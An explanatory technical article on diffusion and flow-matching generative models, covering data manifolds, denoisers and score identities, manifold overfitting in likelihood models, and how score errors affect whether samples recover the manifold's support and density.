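# Do diffusion and flow-based generative models learn the support of a data manifold, and what do off-manifold errors do to their samples?

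## Data manifolds, and how diffusion and flow models generate samples

Diffusion models and flow-matching models are closely related generative models. They train on a collection of examples, most often images, audio or video, and then produce new examples of the same sort. Both start with random noise and turn it into a finished sample in small steps. At each step, the sample moves along a vector field that a neural network has learned from the examples. The field assigns an arrow to every point of space at every noise level. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) explains that the various formulations all fix a process that gradually corrupts data into noise, then build another that runs from noise to data through the same intermediate distributions.

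A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Nearly every point in this space looks like static, and real images occupy only a tiny part of it. A good model has to generate samples in that part, and generate each kind of image about as often as it occurs among real images. A model's samples may all fall in the right part of the space and still include some kinds of image far too often.

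### The manifold hypothesis and its limits

The manifold hypothesis, in its simplest form, is that data in d-dimensional space lie on a smooth set of much lower dimension n, called the data manifold. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) collect the arguments for it in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. Natural images are sparse, in that drawing pixel values uniformly at random would practically never produce one. They also vary smoothly, since you can always deform one slightly and get another. The dimension n then counts the independent ways an image can vary. There is also a statistical argument, which is that the number of examples standard density estimators need grows exponentially with dimension. For data on a manifold the relevant dimension is n, not d, so the success of generative models would be hard to explain if images filled all d dimensions.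 This argument is an inference from the models' success, while the direct evidence is that estimates of n for image datasets are orders of magnitude below d.

Taken literally, the hypothesis is false for almost any recorded data. A camera sensor adds a small error to each pixel separately, which moves the image in all d directions. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls it unlikely that every point of a dataset lies exactly on a manifold, and warns that even small perturbations can obscure the local structure that dimension estimators need. *Flow Matching under Noisy Latent Structure* (2026) accounts for this by modeling each data point as a clean point from a low-dimensional generator plus noise of fixed size. The resulting distribution fills the whole space, however small the noise, and only the generator remains low-dimensional.

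Dimension can also change from place to place. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that "manifold hypothesis" is the wrong name, because being low-dimensional and being a manifold are unrelated properties. A letter Y made of three line segments is one-dimensional but not a manifold, since no neighbourhood of the junction looks like a line. A 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million dimensions is a manifold but not usefully low-dimensional. The paper holds that most real data have branches and varying dimension. The data may also come in separate pieces. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that Brown and colleagues (2023) found that images of one class, such as one handwritten digit, seem to share a connected support, while different classes lie on supports disconnected from one another, each with its own estimated dimension.

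Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues defend the assumption that data lie exactly on a manifold as a first step that explains a good deal even if it is slightly wrong. For off-manifold samples, whether that defence holds depends on scale. If sensor noise displaces real images by 0.001 and a model's samples stray by 0.1, the idealisation does no harm. If the samples stray by less than the sensor noise, their distance to an ideal manifold no longer measures a fault in the model.

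### The geometry, on a circle

The unit circle in the plane is a simple example, with d = 2 and n = 1. If the data are spread uniformly along it, the circle is the support of their distribution, which is the smallest closed set that holds all of the probability. At the point (1, 0), the tangent direction is vertical, because a short vertical move stays on the circle to a first approximation. The normal direction is horizontal, because a horizontal move leaves the circle at a right angle. In general, a manifold has n independent tangent directions and d − n independent normal directions at each point, and for images d − n is much larger than n.

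Every point of the plane except the centre has exactly one nearest point on the circle, called its projection. The centre is equally far from every point on the circle. The set of points with more than one nearest point is the medial axis, and for the circle it is just the centre. Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) call this set the cut-locus in *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*. A tubular neighbourhood is a band around the manifold thin enough to avoid the medial axis. The standard measure of how thick the band can be is the reach, which Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) define in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* as the largest radius r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a unique projection. The circle's reach is 1. A curve with a sharp bend, or with two strands that nearly touch, has a small reach.

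Inside the tube, the arrow from a point x to its projection runs along a normal direction, and its length is the distance from x to the manifold. This distance is a sample's off-manifold error, so a sample at (1.1, 0) has an off-manifold error of 0.1. A model that puts 80% of its samples on the upper half of the circle and the rest on the lower half has only on-manifold error, which is a wrong distribution of probability among points on the circle.

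### Noise, the score and the denoiser

Score-based models generate samples by following the score, the gradient of the log-density, which points toward where data are more common. Data on a manifold have no density in the surrounding space, so this gradient does not exist. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon (2019) trained a network to estimate the score of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the loss fell and then fluctuated irregularly. The loss converged when they added barely visible Gaussian noise (σ = 0.01, with pixel values between 0 and 1). To address the problem, they added noise to the data at many levels and learned the score at each one.

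Write y for a clean data point, z for standard Gaussian noise, and x = y + σz for the noised point. The density p_σ(x) of the noised data is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible y. The gradient of a bump at x is the height of the bump times (y − x)/σ². Dividing the averaged gradient by p_σ(x) turns the heights into weights that sum to one, and those weights are exactly the probabilities of the various clean points y given the noisy point x. Hence

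∇ log p_σ(x) = (E[y | x] − x) / σ².

The conditional average E[y | x] is the denoiser, D(x; σ). The identity can be rearranged as D(x; σ) = x + σ²∇ log p_σ(x), which is often called Tweedie's formula. The conditional average is also the best guess under squared error, so a network can learn it by minimizing that error. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) train a network to recover the clean image from the noisy one with the smallest mean squared error, then compute the score from the network's output. This procedure doesn't require knowing where the manifold is.

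An average of points on a curved set does not generally lie on the set. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers* that the denoiser's output is guaranteed to lie in the convex hull of the support, the set of all weighted averages of its points. For the circle this is the full disc. Even when a noisy point is exactly on the circle, its denoised version is inside it, at distance 0.45 from the centre for σ = 1, 0.86 for σ = 0.5 and 0.995 for σ = 0.1. Wan and colleagues prove that as the noise vanishes, the denoiser tends to the projection onto the support at every point off the medial axis. The centre of the circle is on the medial axis, and by symmetry the denoiser's output there is the centre itself at every noise level, which is as far from the data as a weighted average of data points can be.

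### From noise to a sample

The simplest sampler is the probability-flow ODE, an ordinary differential equation that Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, derived. It uses randomness only for its starting point, and its solutions pass through the same noised distributions p_σ as the corrupted data. In terms of the denoiser,

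dx/dσ = (x − D(x; σ)) / σ,

which the sampler follows from a large σ down to zero. A step from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ by Euler's method (follow the current arrow in a straight line) gives

x′ = D(x; σ) + (σ′/σ)(x − D(x; σ)).

So each step keeps a fraction σ′/σ of the gap between the sample and the denoiser's output and removes the rest. As the noise level falls, the denoiser's output moves from near the mean of all the data to near the mean of a cluster, and finally to near a single point of the support. Wan and colleagues prove that with an exact denoiser, and under mild conditions that allow the data to lie on a manifold, the path converges for almost every starting point and the endpoints follow the data distribution.

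The reverse SDE, a stochastic differential equation, adds fresh noise along the way. One step is

x′ = x + (1 − σ′²/σ²)(D(x; σ) − x) + √(σ² − σ′²) z.

For small steps, the reverse SDE pulls samples toward the denoiser's output twice as strongly as the ODE does. The new noise offsets the extra pull, so both samplers pass through the same distributions when the score is exact. Alieva and colleagues place both in a family of samplers that multiply the score by a factor γ and inject noise of strength √(2(γ − 1)). The ODE has γ = 1 and the usual reverse SDE has γ = 2.

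Karras and colleagues describe the added part as Langevin dynamics running alongside the ODE. A Langevin step leaves the noise level where it is and moves the sample by

x ← x + (ε/2)∇ log p_σ(x) + √ε z,

with a small step size ε. Repeated often enough, it draws samples of p_σ from any starting point, so it pulls a misplaced sample back toward where it should be at that noise level. One can also insert such steps explicitly, as correctors, between the steps of another sampler. Song and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, scoring samples by FID, a distance between feature statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). For one of their two model families, 1,000 steps of the noise-free sampler gave 15.41, twice as many steps gave 10.54, and 1,000 steps with a corrector after each gave 3.51. For the other family the gain was small, from 3.59 to 3.06. Two years later Karras and colleagues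 found that with a better-trained network on CIFAR-10 any added noise made FID worse, while on the more varied ImageNet it still helped. That pattern is what one would expect if correctors mostly repair errors that a better network does not make. FID cannot settle whether the repaired errors were off the manifold, since it responds to wrong frequencies as well.

Correctors can sample separate parts of the data in the wrong proportions, because when two parts do not overlap, the score inside each part does not depend on how much probability that part has. Song and Ermon sampled a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, with weights of one fifth and four fifths, using plain Langevin dynamics with the exact score, and got the wrong proportions. They got the right proportions when they started from a large noise level and lowered it gradually.

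### Flow matching is the same field in other coordinates

Flow matching starts from a path between noise and data instead of a noising process. The path is usually a straight line, x_t = t·y + (1 − t)·z, from a noise sample z at t = 0 to a data point y at t = 1. The velocity along this line is y − z. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) describes training as drawing y and z independently, picking a time t, and regressing a network's output at x_t onto y − z. The lines for many pairs pass through the same point with different velocities, and regression returns their average. According to *StocBench* (2026), Lipman and colleagues (2023) proved that this regression has the same minimiser as regression onto the velocity field that carries the whole noise distribution to the data, a field nobody could compute directly.

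The average velocity is again a function of the denoiser. *Multi-Bandwidth Distribution Matching Distillation* (2026) goes through the algebra: solve the line for the noise, z = (x_t − t·y)/(1 − t), substitute it into y − z, and take the average given x_t. The result is

v_t(x) = (E[y | x_t = x] − x) / (1 − t).

The arrow points from the current position to the average clean point, and its length is what would cover the gap in the remaining time. To recover the earlier notation, divide the line by t: x_t/t = y + ((1 − t)/t)·z. This is ordinary noised data with σ = (1 − t)/t, so the average clean point is D(x_t/t; σ). Wan and colleagues show that the same division turns a whole flow-matching trajectory into a solution of the probability-flow ODE. The score of the distribution of x_t follows from the velocity as well:

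s_t(x) = (t·v_t(x) − x) / (1 − t).

We can therefore run a trained flow model with added noise or run a trained denoiser as a flow. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) gives the conversions for general schedules and states that they are exact for the ideal functions. For trained networks, they rescale the errors. The formula for s_t divides by 1 − t, which goes to zero as the sample nears the data. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) cautions that a score computed this way amplifies velocity errors near the end of sampling and over-concentrates the samples.

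Wan and colleagues analyze the exact flow for data on an n-dimensional plane through the origin. They split the starting noise into a part along the plane and a part perpendicular to it. Under the straight-line schedule, the perpendicular part is multiplied by 1 − t, so it shrinks steadily to zero whatever the distribution on the plane. The part along the plane follows the flow of an n-dimensional model, unaffected by the perpendicular part.

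### Three sources of error

Alieva and colleagues name three ways an actual sampler departs from the ideal one: the learned field is inexact, the steps have finite size, and the starting distribution is slightly wrong.

The learned field is more accurate in some places than in others. The training loss weights errors at each point by how often noised training data fall there, so it barely constrains the network where such data are rare. In Song and Ermon's example with two Gaussians, the estimated score was reliable only near the two centres. A sample that strays into a region with little data may therefore follow directions that training did little to correct.

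Step size matters because the target moves between steps. In the extreme case, sampling for the circle takes a single Euler step from σ = 80, the starting value that Karras and colleagues use, down to zero. From a typical starting point, about 100 units from the centre, that step returns the denoiser's output, which lies within 0.01 of the centre. The sample is off the manifold by almost the full radius, even though the denoiser is perfect. The error goes away with many steps, but how they are spaced across noise levels also matters. Karras and colleagues found a spacing that made the numerical error nearly equal at every step, then got better images from spacings that put even more of the steps at low noise. They took this as a sign that errors at low noise do disproportionate damage.

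The starting error arises because the sampler begins with pure Gaussian noise, whereas the noised data at the highest σ still contain a faint trace of the original data. Raising the highest σ shrinks the mismatch, but Alieva and colleagues point out that one network has to handle all noise levels, so a wider range can reduce accuracy at low noise levels. Straight-line flow matching does not have this mismatch, since x_0 is pure noise by construction.

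### What "learning the support" can mean

Claims that a model learns the support of its data use the phrase in at least four senses.

- Identical support: the smallest closed set holding all of the model's probability is the same set as for the data.
- Vanishing mass outside a tube: for any fixed small radius r, the probability that a sample lies farther than r from the manifold goes to zero as the sampler or the training improves.
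- Small Hausdorff distance: no point of the model's support is far from the manifold, and no point of the manifold is far from the model's support. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two worst-case gaps.
- Coverage: in the definition of Shen and colleagues, every ball of radius δ on the manifold gets at least c times the probability that the data give it, for a constant c that does not depend on the number of training examples.

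None of these is a refinement of all the others. Four imperfect models of the uniform circle make the differences visible.

| Model | Identical support | Mass farther than 0.05 from the circle | Hausdorff distance | Coverage at small δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the right half only | no | 0 | 1.41 | fails |
| 99.9% on the right half, 0.1% on the left | yes | 0 | 0 | holds, with c = 0.002 |
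| 99% exact data, 1% at the centre | no | 1% | 1 | holds, with c = 0.99 |
| Exact data plus noise of σ = 0.01 | no | under one in a million | infinite | fails, but holds after projection onto the circle |

Identical support is the least informative criterion in practice. Any leftover Gaussian noise makes the supports differ, and some samplers leave noise in on purpose. The flow-matching baseline in *StocBench*, for example, keeps a small amount at the final time. Yet a model that gives half of the circle almost no probability still passes. The Hausdorff distance also ignores probability, so a single rare sample far from the data can make it large. The mass outside a tube and coverage do take probability into account. The first shows whether samples fall where there are no data, and the second shows whether the samples miss part of the data.

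The model in the top row of the table could result if a collection fault left only points from the right half of the circle in the training set and a network learned the denoiser for those points perfectly. Every sample would land on the circle, so any test of the distance between samples and the manifold would give a perfect result, even though half of the manifold would be missing. The main theorems of Alieva and colleagues, which they summarise as exact recovery of the support, bound this same distance, so a half-circle of samples would satisfy the bound. They connect this gap in coverage to faults that practitioners already report under other names, such as wrong mode amplitudes and bias toward particular subgroups, and add that noise-free samplers tend to recover only some parts of the support.

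## Why learning a density differs from learning its support

Many generative models learn by maximum likelihood. The model defines a density over the whole space, and training raises that density at the data points. For data on a manifold, this can produce a model with the right support but an arbitrary distribution on it. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, call this failure manifold overfitting.

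### Infinite divergences

Suppose the data lie on the line y = 0 in the plane, where x and y are now the plane's coordinates. A density in the plane gives the probability of a region as an integral over its area. The line has no area, so every such density gives it probability 0, but the data distribution gives it probability 1. The data therefore have no density in the plane. They can still have a density p(x) per unit of length along the line. Similarly, data on a curved n-dimensional manifold can have a density per unit of n-dimensional volume.

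The KL divergence from the data to a model is the average, over data points, of the log of the ratio between the data density and the model density. By definition, it is infinite if some set has positive probability under the data and zero probability under the model. Any model with a density in the plane gives the line zero probability, so its KL divergence is infinite. The divergence in the other direction is also infinite, because the model puts all its probability off the line, where the data have none. This is true however close the model's samples are to the line. If the model is the data distribution plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is infinite for every σ above 0, even 0.000001, and zero at σ = 0. It is also infinite for a perfect copy of the data shifted to the line y = 0.001.

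The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.001 for the shifted copy and about 0.8σ for noise of size σ in the y direction, so it falls smoothly to zero as the model improves. But it is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions, and it combines the two kinds of error in one number. Moving 1% of the samples by 1 along the line gives a distance of 0.01, and so does moving every sample by 0.01 in the normal direction.

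### Manifold overfitting

The usual justification for maximum likelihood is that the KL divergence equals E[log p] − E[log q], where p is the data density and q is the model density. The first term does not depend on the model, so raising the likelihood lowers the divergence. This argument requires the divergence to be finite. For data on the line, the equality fails, but the average log-likelihood is still finite and training can raise it.

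Take a model that multiplies a density q(x) along the line by a Gaussian in y of width ε. At every data point y is zero, where the Gaussian has height 1/(ε√(2π)), so the expected log-likelihood is

E[log q(x)] − log ε − ½ log 2π.

As ε shrinks, the log-likelihood grows without limit, whatever q is. If a poor choice of q lowers the log-likelihood by 1 nat (the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms), shrinking ε by a factor of e offsets the loss. For example, let the data be uniform on the segment from 0 to 1, and let q put 90% of its probability on the left half. This lowers the log-likelihood by 0.51 nats, so the badly skewed model with ε = 0.006 has the same likelihood as the correct one with ε = 0.01.

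At any fixed ε, the correct q still has the highest likelihood, and an optimiser that could adjust q and ε separately and perfectly would find it. But a real network has limited capacity and uses the same parameters for both. Real data also has many more normal directions, and with d − n of them the second term becomes −(d − n) log ε. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072 and n = 20, the value that Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use in their image experiments, reducing ε by 0.1% raises the log-likelihood by about 3 nats per data point. That is enough to offset a density along the manifold that is 20 times too low at every data point.

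Their theorem generalizes the argument. For any distribution with a continuous, positive density along an n-dimensional manifold in d dimensions, there is a sequence of full-dimensional models that converges to it, while the models' densities go to infinity at every point of the manifold and to zero away from it. The proof adds Gaussian noise to the chosen distribution and lets the noise's standard deviation σ shrink to zero. Close to the manifold, the noised density is roughly the density along the manifold times (2πσ²)^(−(d−n)/2), which grows without bound as σ shrinks. The chosen distribution need not be the true one, so the likelihood of the data can go to infinity while the model converges to the wrong distribution. The original proof covered analytic manifolds, which convergent power series describe locally. In their 2024 survey, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues extend it to all smooth manifolds.

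Two toy experiments in the 2022 paper show the pattern. The first used data that equal −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. A variational autoencoder, which decodes a random code into a Gaussian in data space, learned a density with peaks near both values. But when Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues rounded its output to the nearer value, 1 had a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7. In the second, the data lay on a circle, mostly on its right side. An energy-based model, a network that outputs an unnormalised log-density, learned a density that was concentrated around the circle but highest at the top.

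Manifold overfitting is harder to detect than ordinary overfitting. A model that memorises its training examples gives new examples a low likelihood, which shows up on a test set. Under manifold overfitting, new examples get a very high likelihood because they lie on the same manifold as the training data. More data does not help either, since the theorem concerns the exact expectation over the data distribution.

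High likelihood does not even guarantee the correct support. Suppose the data lie on a line in the plane, and a model puts half its probability in a strip of width ε around the right-hand half of the data and spreads the rest over the plane as a broad, fixed Gaussian. As ε shrinks to zero, the model's expected log-likelihood goes to infinity because it contains the term −½ log ε, but half the model's samples still land off the line. A model can also alternate between two wrong distributions as its likelihood rises, and never converge.

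A penalty strong enough to keep the likelihood numerically stable also prevents the model from converging to the data distribution. This follows from a result that Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove in the survey. If full-dimensional models converge to a distribution on a set of zero volume, their densities must grow without bound near every point of that set. Wherever the densities have a limit away from the set, that limit is almost always zero. The result holds for any training method, even if the set has corners or branches.

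### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow turns d-dimensional Gaussian noise into data with an invertible, differentiable map f. Its log-density at a point x is

log p_Z(f⁻¹(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p_Z is the Gaussian density and J is the matrix of derivatives of the inverse map. Gaussian noise fills the whole space, and so does its image under an invertible map of the whole space, which means that no such flow has a lower-dimensional support. It can only flatten the noise toward the manifold. In the plane, the map (z₁, z₂) → (z₁, εz₂) squeezes the Gaussian onto the line y = 0, and the log-determinant of its inverse is −log ε, the same unlimited term as before.

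Practical flows have limited flexibility, so they can also leave a good deal of probability off the manifold. In *Spread Flows for Manifold Modelling*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a small flow on points along a sine curve in the plane, and its samples were poor. When they mapped the data back to the noise space, the curve was curled up as though filling the two-dimensional Gaussian. They conclude that the network wastes capacity on curling the curve. In *ManiFlow*, Postels, Danelljan and colleagues (2022) found that a flow trained on clean points from a circle failed to reproduce their distribution.

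### Repairs and their costs

The most common repair is to add noise to the training data. In the example of the line, Gaussian noise of size σ changes the expected log-likelihood to

E[log q(x)] − log ε − σ²/(2ε²) − ½ log 2π,

which is highest at ε = σ. A thinner model now loses likelihood, and the best q is a slightly blurred version of the true distribution. The cost is that the model learns the noised data, so even a perfect one has an off-manifold error of about σ√(d − n). For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.01 and n = 20, that is 0.55. Reducing σ makes the error smaller but the target density more sharply peaked. At σ = 0.01, going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.01 still gains 4.1 nats per normal direction.

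Postels and colleagues train on noisy data, then move each generated sample toward a nearby maximum of the learned density. On the circle, this brought samples back to the manifold. However, it takes several extra gradient steps per sample, and where the true density is uneven, it can also push samples along the manifold toward more probable points.

Two-stage training removes the mismatch in dimension instead. An autoencoder first learns to encode images as n-dimensional codes and decode them back into images. A second model then learns the density of the codes. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that if the decoder reconstructs the data perfectly and the data have a smooth density along the manifold, the codes have an ordinary n-dimensional density. The KL divergence can then be finite again, and decoding a correctly learned code distribution gives the data distribution. The survey connects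 two-stage training to the Wasserstein distance between the data and model distributions. When the second model matches the code distribution exactly, the average reconstruction error is an upper bound on this distance, because moving each data point to its reconstruction turns the data distribution into the model's.

The 2022 paper compares the two repairs by FID (lower is better) on several datasets, including MNIST's handwritten digits. In the selection below, the single-stage models are the paper's larger versions, and the two-stage variational autoencoder uses a normalizing flow as its second stage. The autoregressive model generates pixel values one at a time.

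| Model | Dataset | Likelihood training | With added noise | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | MNIST | 184.0 | 185.9 | 70.3 |
| Variational autoencoder | CIFAR-10 | 257.8 | 257.8 | 175.1 |
| Energy-based | MNIST | 84.2 | 101.0 | 75.4 |
| Energy-based | CIFAR-10 | 201.4 | 200.6 | 187.4 |
| Autoregressive | MNIST | 98.7 | 34.7 | 72.0 |
| Autoregressive | CIFAR-10 | 162.6 | 136.1 | 186.9 |

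Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues conclude that two-stage models consistently perform better and that adding noise does not fix the problem. Their results for the first two model types support this, but those for the autoregressive model do not. Noise improved that model a great deal, enough to beat its two-stage counterpart on both datasets. The comparison is weaker evidence for manifold overfitting than the toy experiments, because some of the FID scores are marked as unreliable and FID responds to errors both on and off the manifold.

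In a two-stage model, if the second stage produces a code unlike any that the encoder gave to real data, the decoder may map it to a point off the manifold. The designer also has to choose the dimension of the codes. Too few dimensions lose part of the data, but with too many the codes lie on a thin set, so a second stage trained by likelihood has a milder form of the original problem. Latent diffusion models also have two stages, but their second stage is a diffusion model, which can handle a thin set of codes.

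Injective flows generate samples on an n-dimensional surface within the d-dimensional data space. Brehmer and Cranmer (2020), in *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation*, do this by padding an n-dimensional noise vector with d − n zeros and applying an invertible map. The model's density is defined only on the surface, so each data point is projected onto it before its likelihood is computed. Maximizing the likelihood of the projected points can select the wrong surface. In their example, the data follow a standard Gaussian along the vertical axis, and the model is a Gaussian of width s along a line through the origin at angle α to the horizontal. A data point at height v projects to position v sin α on this line, so the expected log-likelihood is −log s − sin²α/(2s²) plus a constant. If s = sin α, the expected log-likelihood goes to infinity as the line tilts toward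 the horizontal. The model then puts almost all of its samples near the origin, on a line nearly perpendicular to the data.

Adding the reconstruction error to the same loss did not remove this solution. Brehmer and Cranmer therefore fit the surface by reconstruction error alone and use likelihood only to fit the density on it. The method assumes that n is known and, in its basic form, that the manifold is connected and a single coordinate system can cover it. Evaluating the likelihood also takes a lot of computation, because the determinant no longer splits into easily computed terms for each layer.

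Spread divergences add the same noise to the data and to the model, then take the KL divergence between the results. This is well defined for any pair of supports, and with Gaussian noise it is zero only if the original distributions are equal. The noise is used only in the comparison, so the model's samples stay clean. Zhang and colleagues apply this to flows whose starting Gaussian can collapse to fewer dimensions during training. Computing the divergence requires the entropy of the noised data after the flow has mapped them back, which is hard to obtain. They drop this term and restrict the flow to maps that preserve volume, which leaves an upper bound on the divergence. According to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, the bound does not become exact even at the optimum, so minimizing it does not give the same guarantee as minimizing the original divergence.

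### Training at many noise levels

Learning the score instead of the density does not remove the problem by itself. Score matching fits a network s to the score without knowing the true score, by minimizing the average over the data of

½‖s‖² + tr ∇s,

where the second term is the sum of the derivatives of each component of s in its own direction. When the data have a density over the whole space, this equals half the expected squared error of s, up to a constant. For data on the line y = 0, consider a network whose y component is −y/ε². At the data points this component is zero and its derivative is −1/ε², so the loss goes to minus infinity as ε shrinks. With noise of size σ, the same component contributes σ²/(2ε⁴) − 1/ε², which has its minimum at ε = σ.

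Song and Ermon's CIFAR-10 test used a version of this loss called sliced score matching, which estimates the derivative term from random directions to save computation. The loss was erratic on clean images but converged when slight noise was added. The calculation predicts an erratic loss if clean images occupy a thin set, but the result does not show that the set is a manifold. CIFAR-10 pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the clean images lie on a grid of isolated points, and the noise blurs this grid as well.

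Training at a single small noise level makes the score well defined, but the noised distribution is still sharply peaked and provides almost no training data away from the manifold, while a single large noise level gives a distribution that is easier to learn but far from that of the data. Song and Ermon's method trains one network on the whole range of noise levels, so the network can apply what it learned at high noise to low noise. Sampling can then start at high noise, where separate parts of the data overlap and the score depends on their relative frequencies.

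Diffusion models avoid manifold overfitting because every distribution they learn includes noise and so has a density. Their training loss is also a squared error, with a finite minimum at the correct denoiser for each noise level. In the example of the line, the score at noise level σ has two components. The x component is the derivative of log p_σ(x), where p_σ is the blurred density along the line, and the y component is −y/σ². An error in the x component adds to the loss, and no choice of y component can offset it.

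One objection is that diffusion models are likelihood models too, since for data with a density, a particular weighting of the noise levels makes the denoising loss an upper bound on the KL divergence. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues answer in their survey that the likelihood argument is sound for each noised distribution, and that the clean distribution follows as the limit when the noise goes to zero. They knew of no proof for flow matching on a manifold, but conjectured that it works. Wan and colleagues have since proved a convergence theorem that covers the case of an exact velocity field.

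The probability-flow ODE also makes a diffusion model a kind of normalizing flow, so one can compute its likelihood. This likelihood is unstable in the way the survey proves for all full-dimensional models, even when training was stable and the samples are good. Even with a well-behaved loss, the support is easier to learn than the density, because the normal part of the score is much larger than the tangential part at low noise, and the support can be learned despite much larger errors than the density can.

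## What the score contains close to the manifold

In *When Scores Learn Geometry*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) work out how accurate a score must be to give the right support, and how accurate it must be to give the right density. They start by expanding the log-density of the noised data near the manifold at low noise.

### The small-noise expansion

Let p be the data density per unit of n-dimensional volume on the manifold, P(x) the projection of a nearby point x, and dist(x) the distance between x and P(x). The noised density p_σ(x) averages Gaussian bumps (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)) over the clean points y. When σ is small, only clean points close to P(x) contribute much. If the manifold is flat there, and y lies at a distance u from P(x), Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖x − y‖² = dist(x)² + u². The factor containing dist(x) then comes out of the average, p is nearly constant over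 the short range that matters, and the Gaussian in u integrates to (2πσ²)^(n/2). Taking logs gives

log p_σ(x) = −dist(x)²/(2σ²) − ((d − n)/2) log(2πσ²) + log p(P(x)) + H(x) + o(1),

where H(x) corrects for curvature and o(1) stands for a remainder that vanishes as σ goes to zero. This way of approximating an integral from the neighbourhood of its largest contribution is called Laplace's method. Li and colleagues prove that the remainder vanishes uniformly over a thin tube if the manifold is smooth, bounded and without edges, and the density on it is smooth and nowhere zero.

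For the unit circle, H(x) is −½ log r, where r is the distance from the centre. A point just inside the circle is closer to the neighbouring parts of the curve than a point just outside, so the noised density is slightly higher inside. The gradient of the expansion gives the two components of the score:

radial: −(r − 1)/σ² − 1/(2r)

tangential: (1/r) · d log p/dθ

Suppose p is proportional to exp(cos θ), which makes the rightmost point 7.4 times as likely as the leftmost. At σ = 0.01 and r = 1.1, the distance term is −1,000 and the curvature term is about −0.5. The tangential component, the only one that depends on the data density, is never larger than about 1.

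The radial component is zero slightly inside the circle, at r ≈ 1 − σ²/2, which is why the denoiser moves a point on the circle to a distance of 0.995 from the centre at σ = 0.1. Li and Yao (2026), in *Curvature-driven manifold fitting under unbounded isotropic noise*, find the same effect for uniform data on any smooth manifold. Along the normal direction, the noised density peaks at a distance from the manifold of nσ²/2 times the mean curvature.

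An expansion of the log-density does not automatically give an expansion of the score, because a small remainder can have a large gradient. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, assume a smoother density and prove the expansion for the score directly. Multiplying this expansion by σ² shows that the denoiser equals the projection P(x) plus a correction of order σ². A score error of size δ therefore moves the estimated projection by only σ²δ. Earlier analyses had found the projection term but, according to Li and colleagues, left the density in an unspecified bounded remainder.

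At a fixed distance from the manifold, the distance term exceeds the others by a factor of order σ⁻². But for most noised training points the distance shrinks with σ, because the noise displaces them by about σ in each normal direction, so the normal part of the score is about 1/σ per direction. For CIFAR-10 images with d = 3,072, n = 20 and σ = 0.01, its total length is about 5,500. This is less than σ⁻², but a tangential component of size 1 is still a tiny part of what the network has to learn.

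### Error limits for the support and the density

To state their main theorem, Li and colleagues take the distribution that a sampler actually produces and compare its score with the exact score ∇log p_σ. Let E be the largest difference between the two anywhere in a bounded region that contains the tube and, in the limit, all of the samples. The theorem has three parts:

- If E grows more slowly than σ⁻² as σ goes to zero, written E = o(σ⁻²), the samples concentrate on the manifold. The probability of a sample farther away than any fixed distance goes to zero.
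- If E is of order 1, so that it neither grows nor vanishes, the samples can converge to any smooth, positive density on the manifold.
- If E goes to zero, written E = o(1), the samples converge to the data distribution.

The proof converts a bound on the score error into a bound on the log-density error. Along a path between two points, the log-density error can change by at most E times the length of the path. Both densities integrate to one, which fixes the remaining constant. If E = o(σ⁻²), the log-density at distance δ from the manifold is still −δ²/(2σ²) to leading order, so the density there vanishes as σ shrinks. The second part follows from replacing log p in the expansion with the log of any other smooth, positive density. This changes the score only by the gradient of the difference between the two logs, and that gradient does not grow as σ shrinks.

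Errors within the first limit can concentrate the samples on a single point of the manifold. Suppose the data are uniform on the circle and the score has a constant error of length 1/σ that points to the right. Since 1/σ grows more slowly than σ⁻², the samples still converge to the circle. But their density along it becomes proportional to exp(cos θ/σ), and at σ = 0.01 about 95% of them land within 0.2 of the rightmost point. As σ goes to zero, they all converge to that point. The result for the support therefore limits the mass outside a tube around the manifold but doesn't guarantee that the samples cover the manifold.

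Bounded errors preserve some coverage. If E is at most 1 near the circle, it can change the relative density of two points by at most a factor of e^π, because no two points are more than π apart around the circle. So every arc keeps at least about 4% of its correct probability.

### A faulty score on a line

To see why the limits differ, suppose that the data are uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in the plane, that a Langevin sampler runs at a fixed σ until its distribution stops changing, and that samples cannot leave through the ends of the segment. In the normal direction, y, the sampler follows the score −y/σ² plus an error e. The two cancel at y = σ²e, and the samples settle around that height with a spread of σ. At σ = 0.01, an error of 1 moves them by 0.0001, an error of 100 moves them by 0.01, which equals their spread, and an error of 10,000 moves them by 1.

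Along the line, the exact score is zero, so it does not counteract the error. The samples converge to a density proportional to exp(ex), where e is the error. An error of 1 puts 62% of the samples in the right half of the segment. An error of 100, which was harmless in the normal direction, puts 99% of them within 0.05 of the right-hand end.

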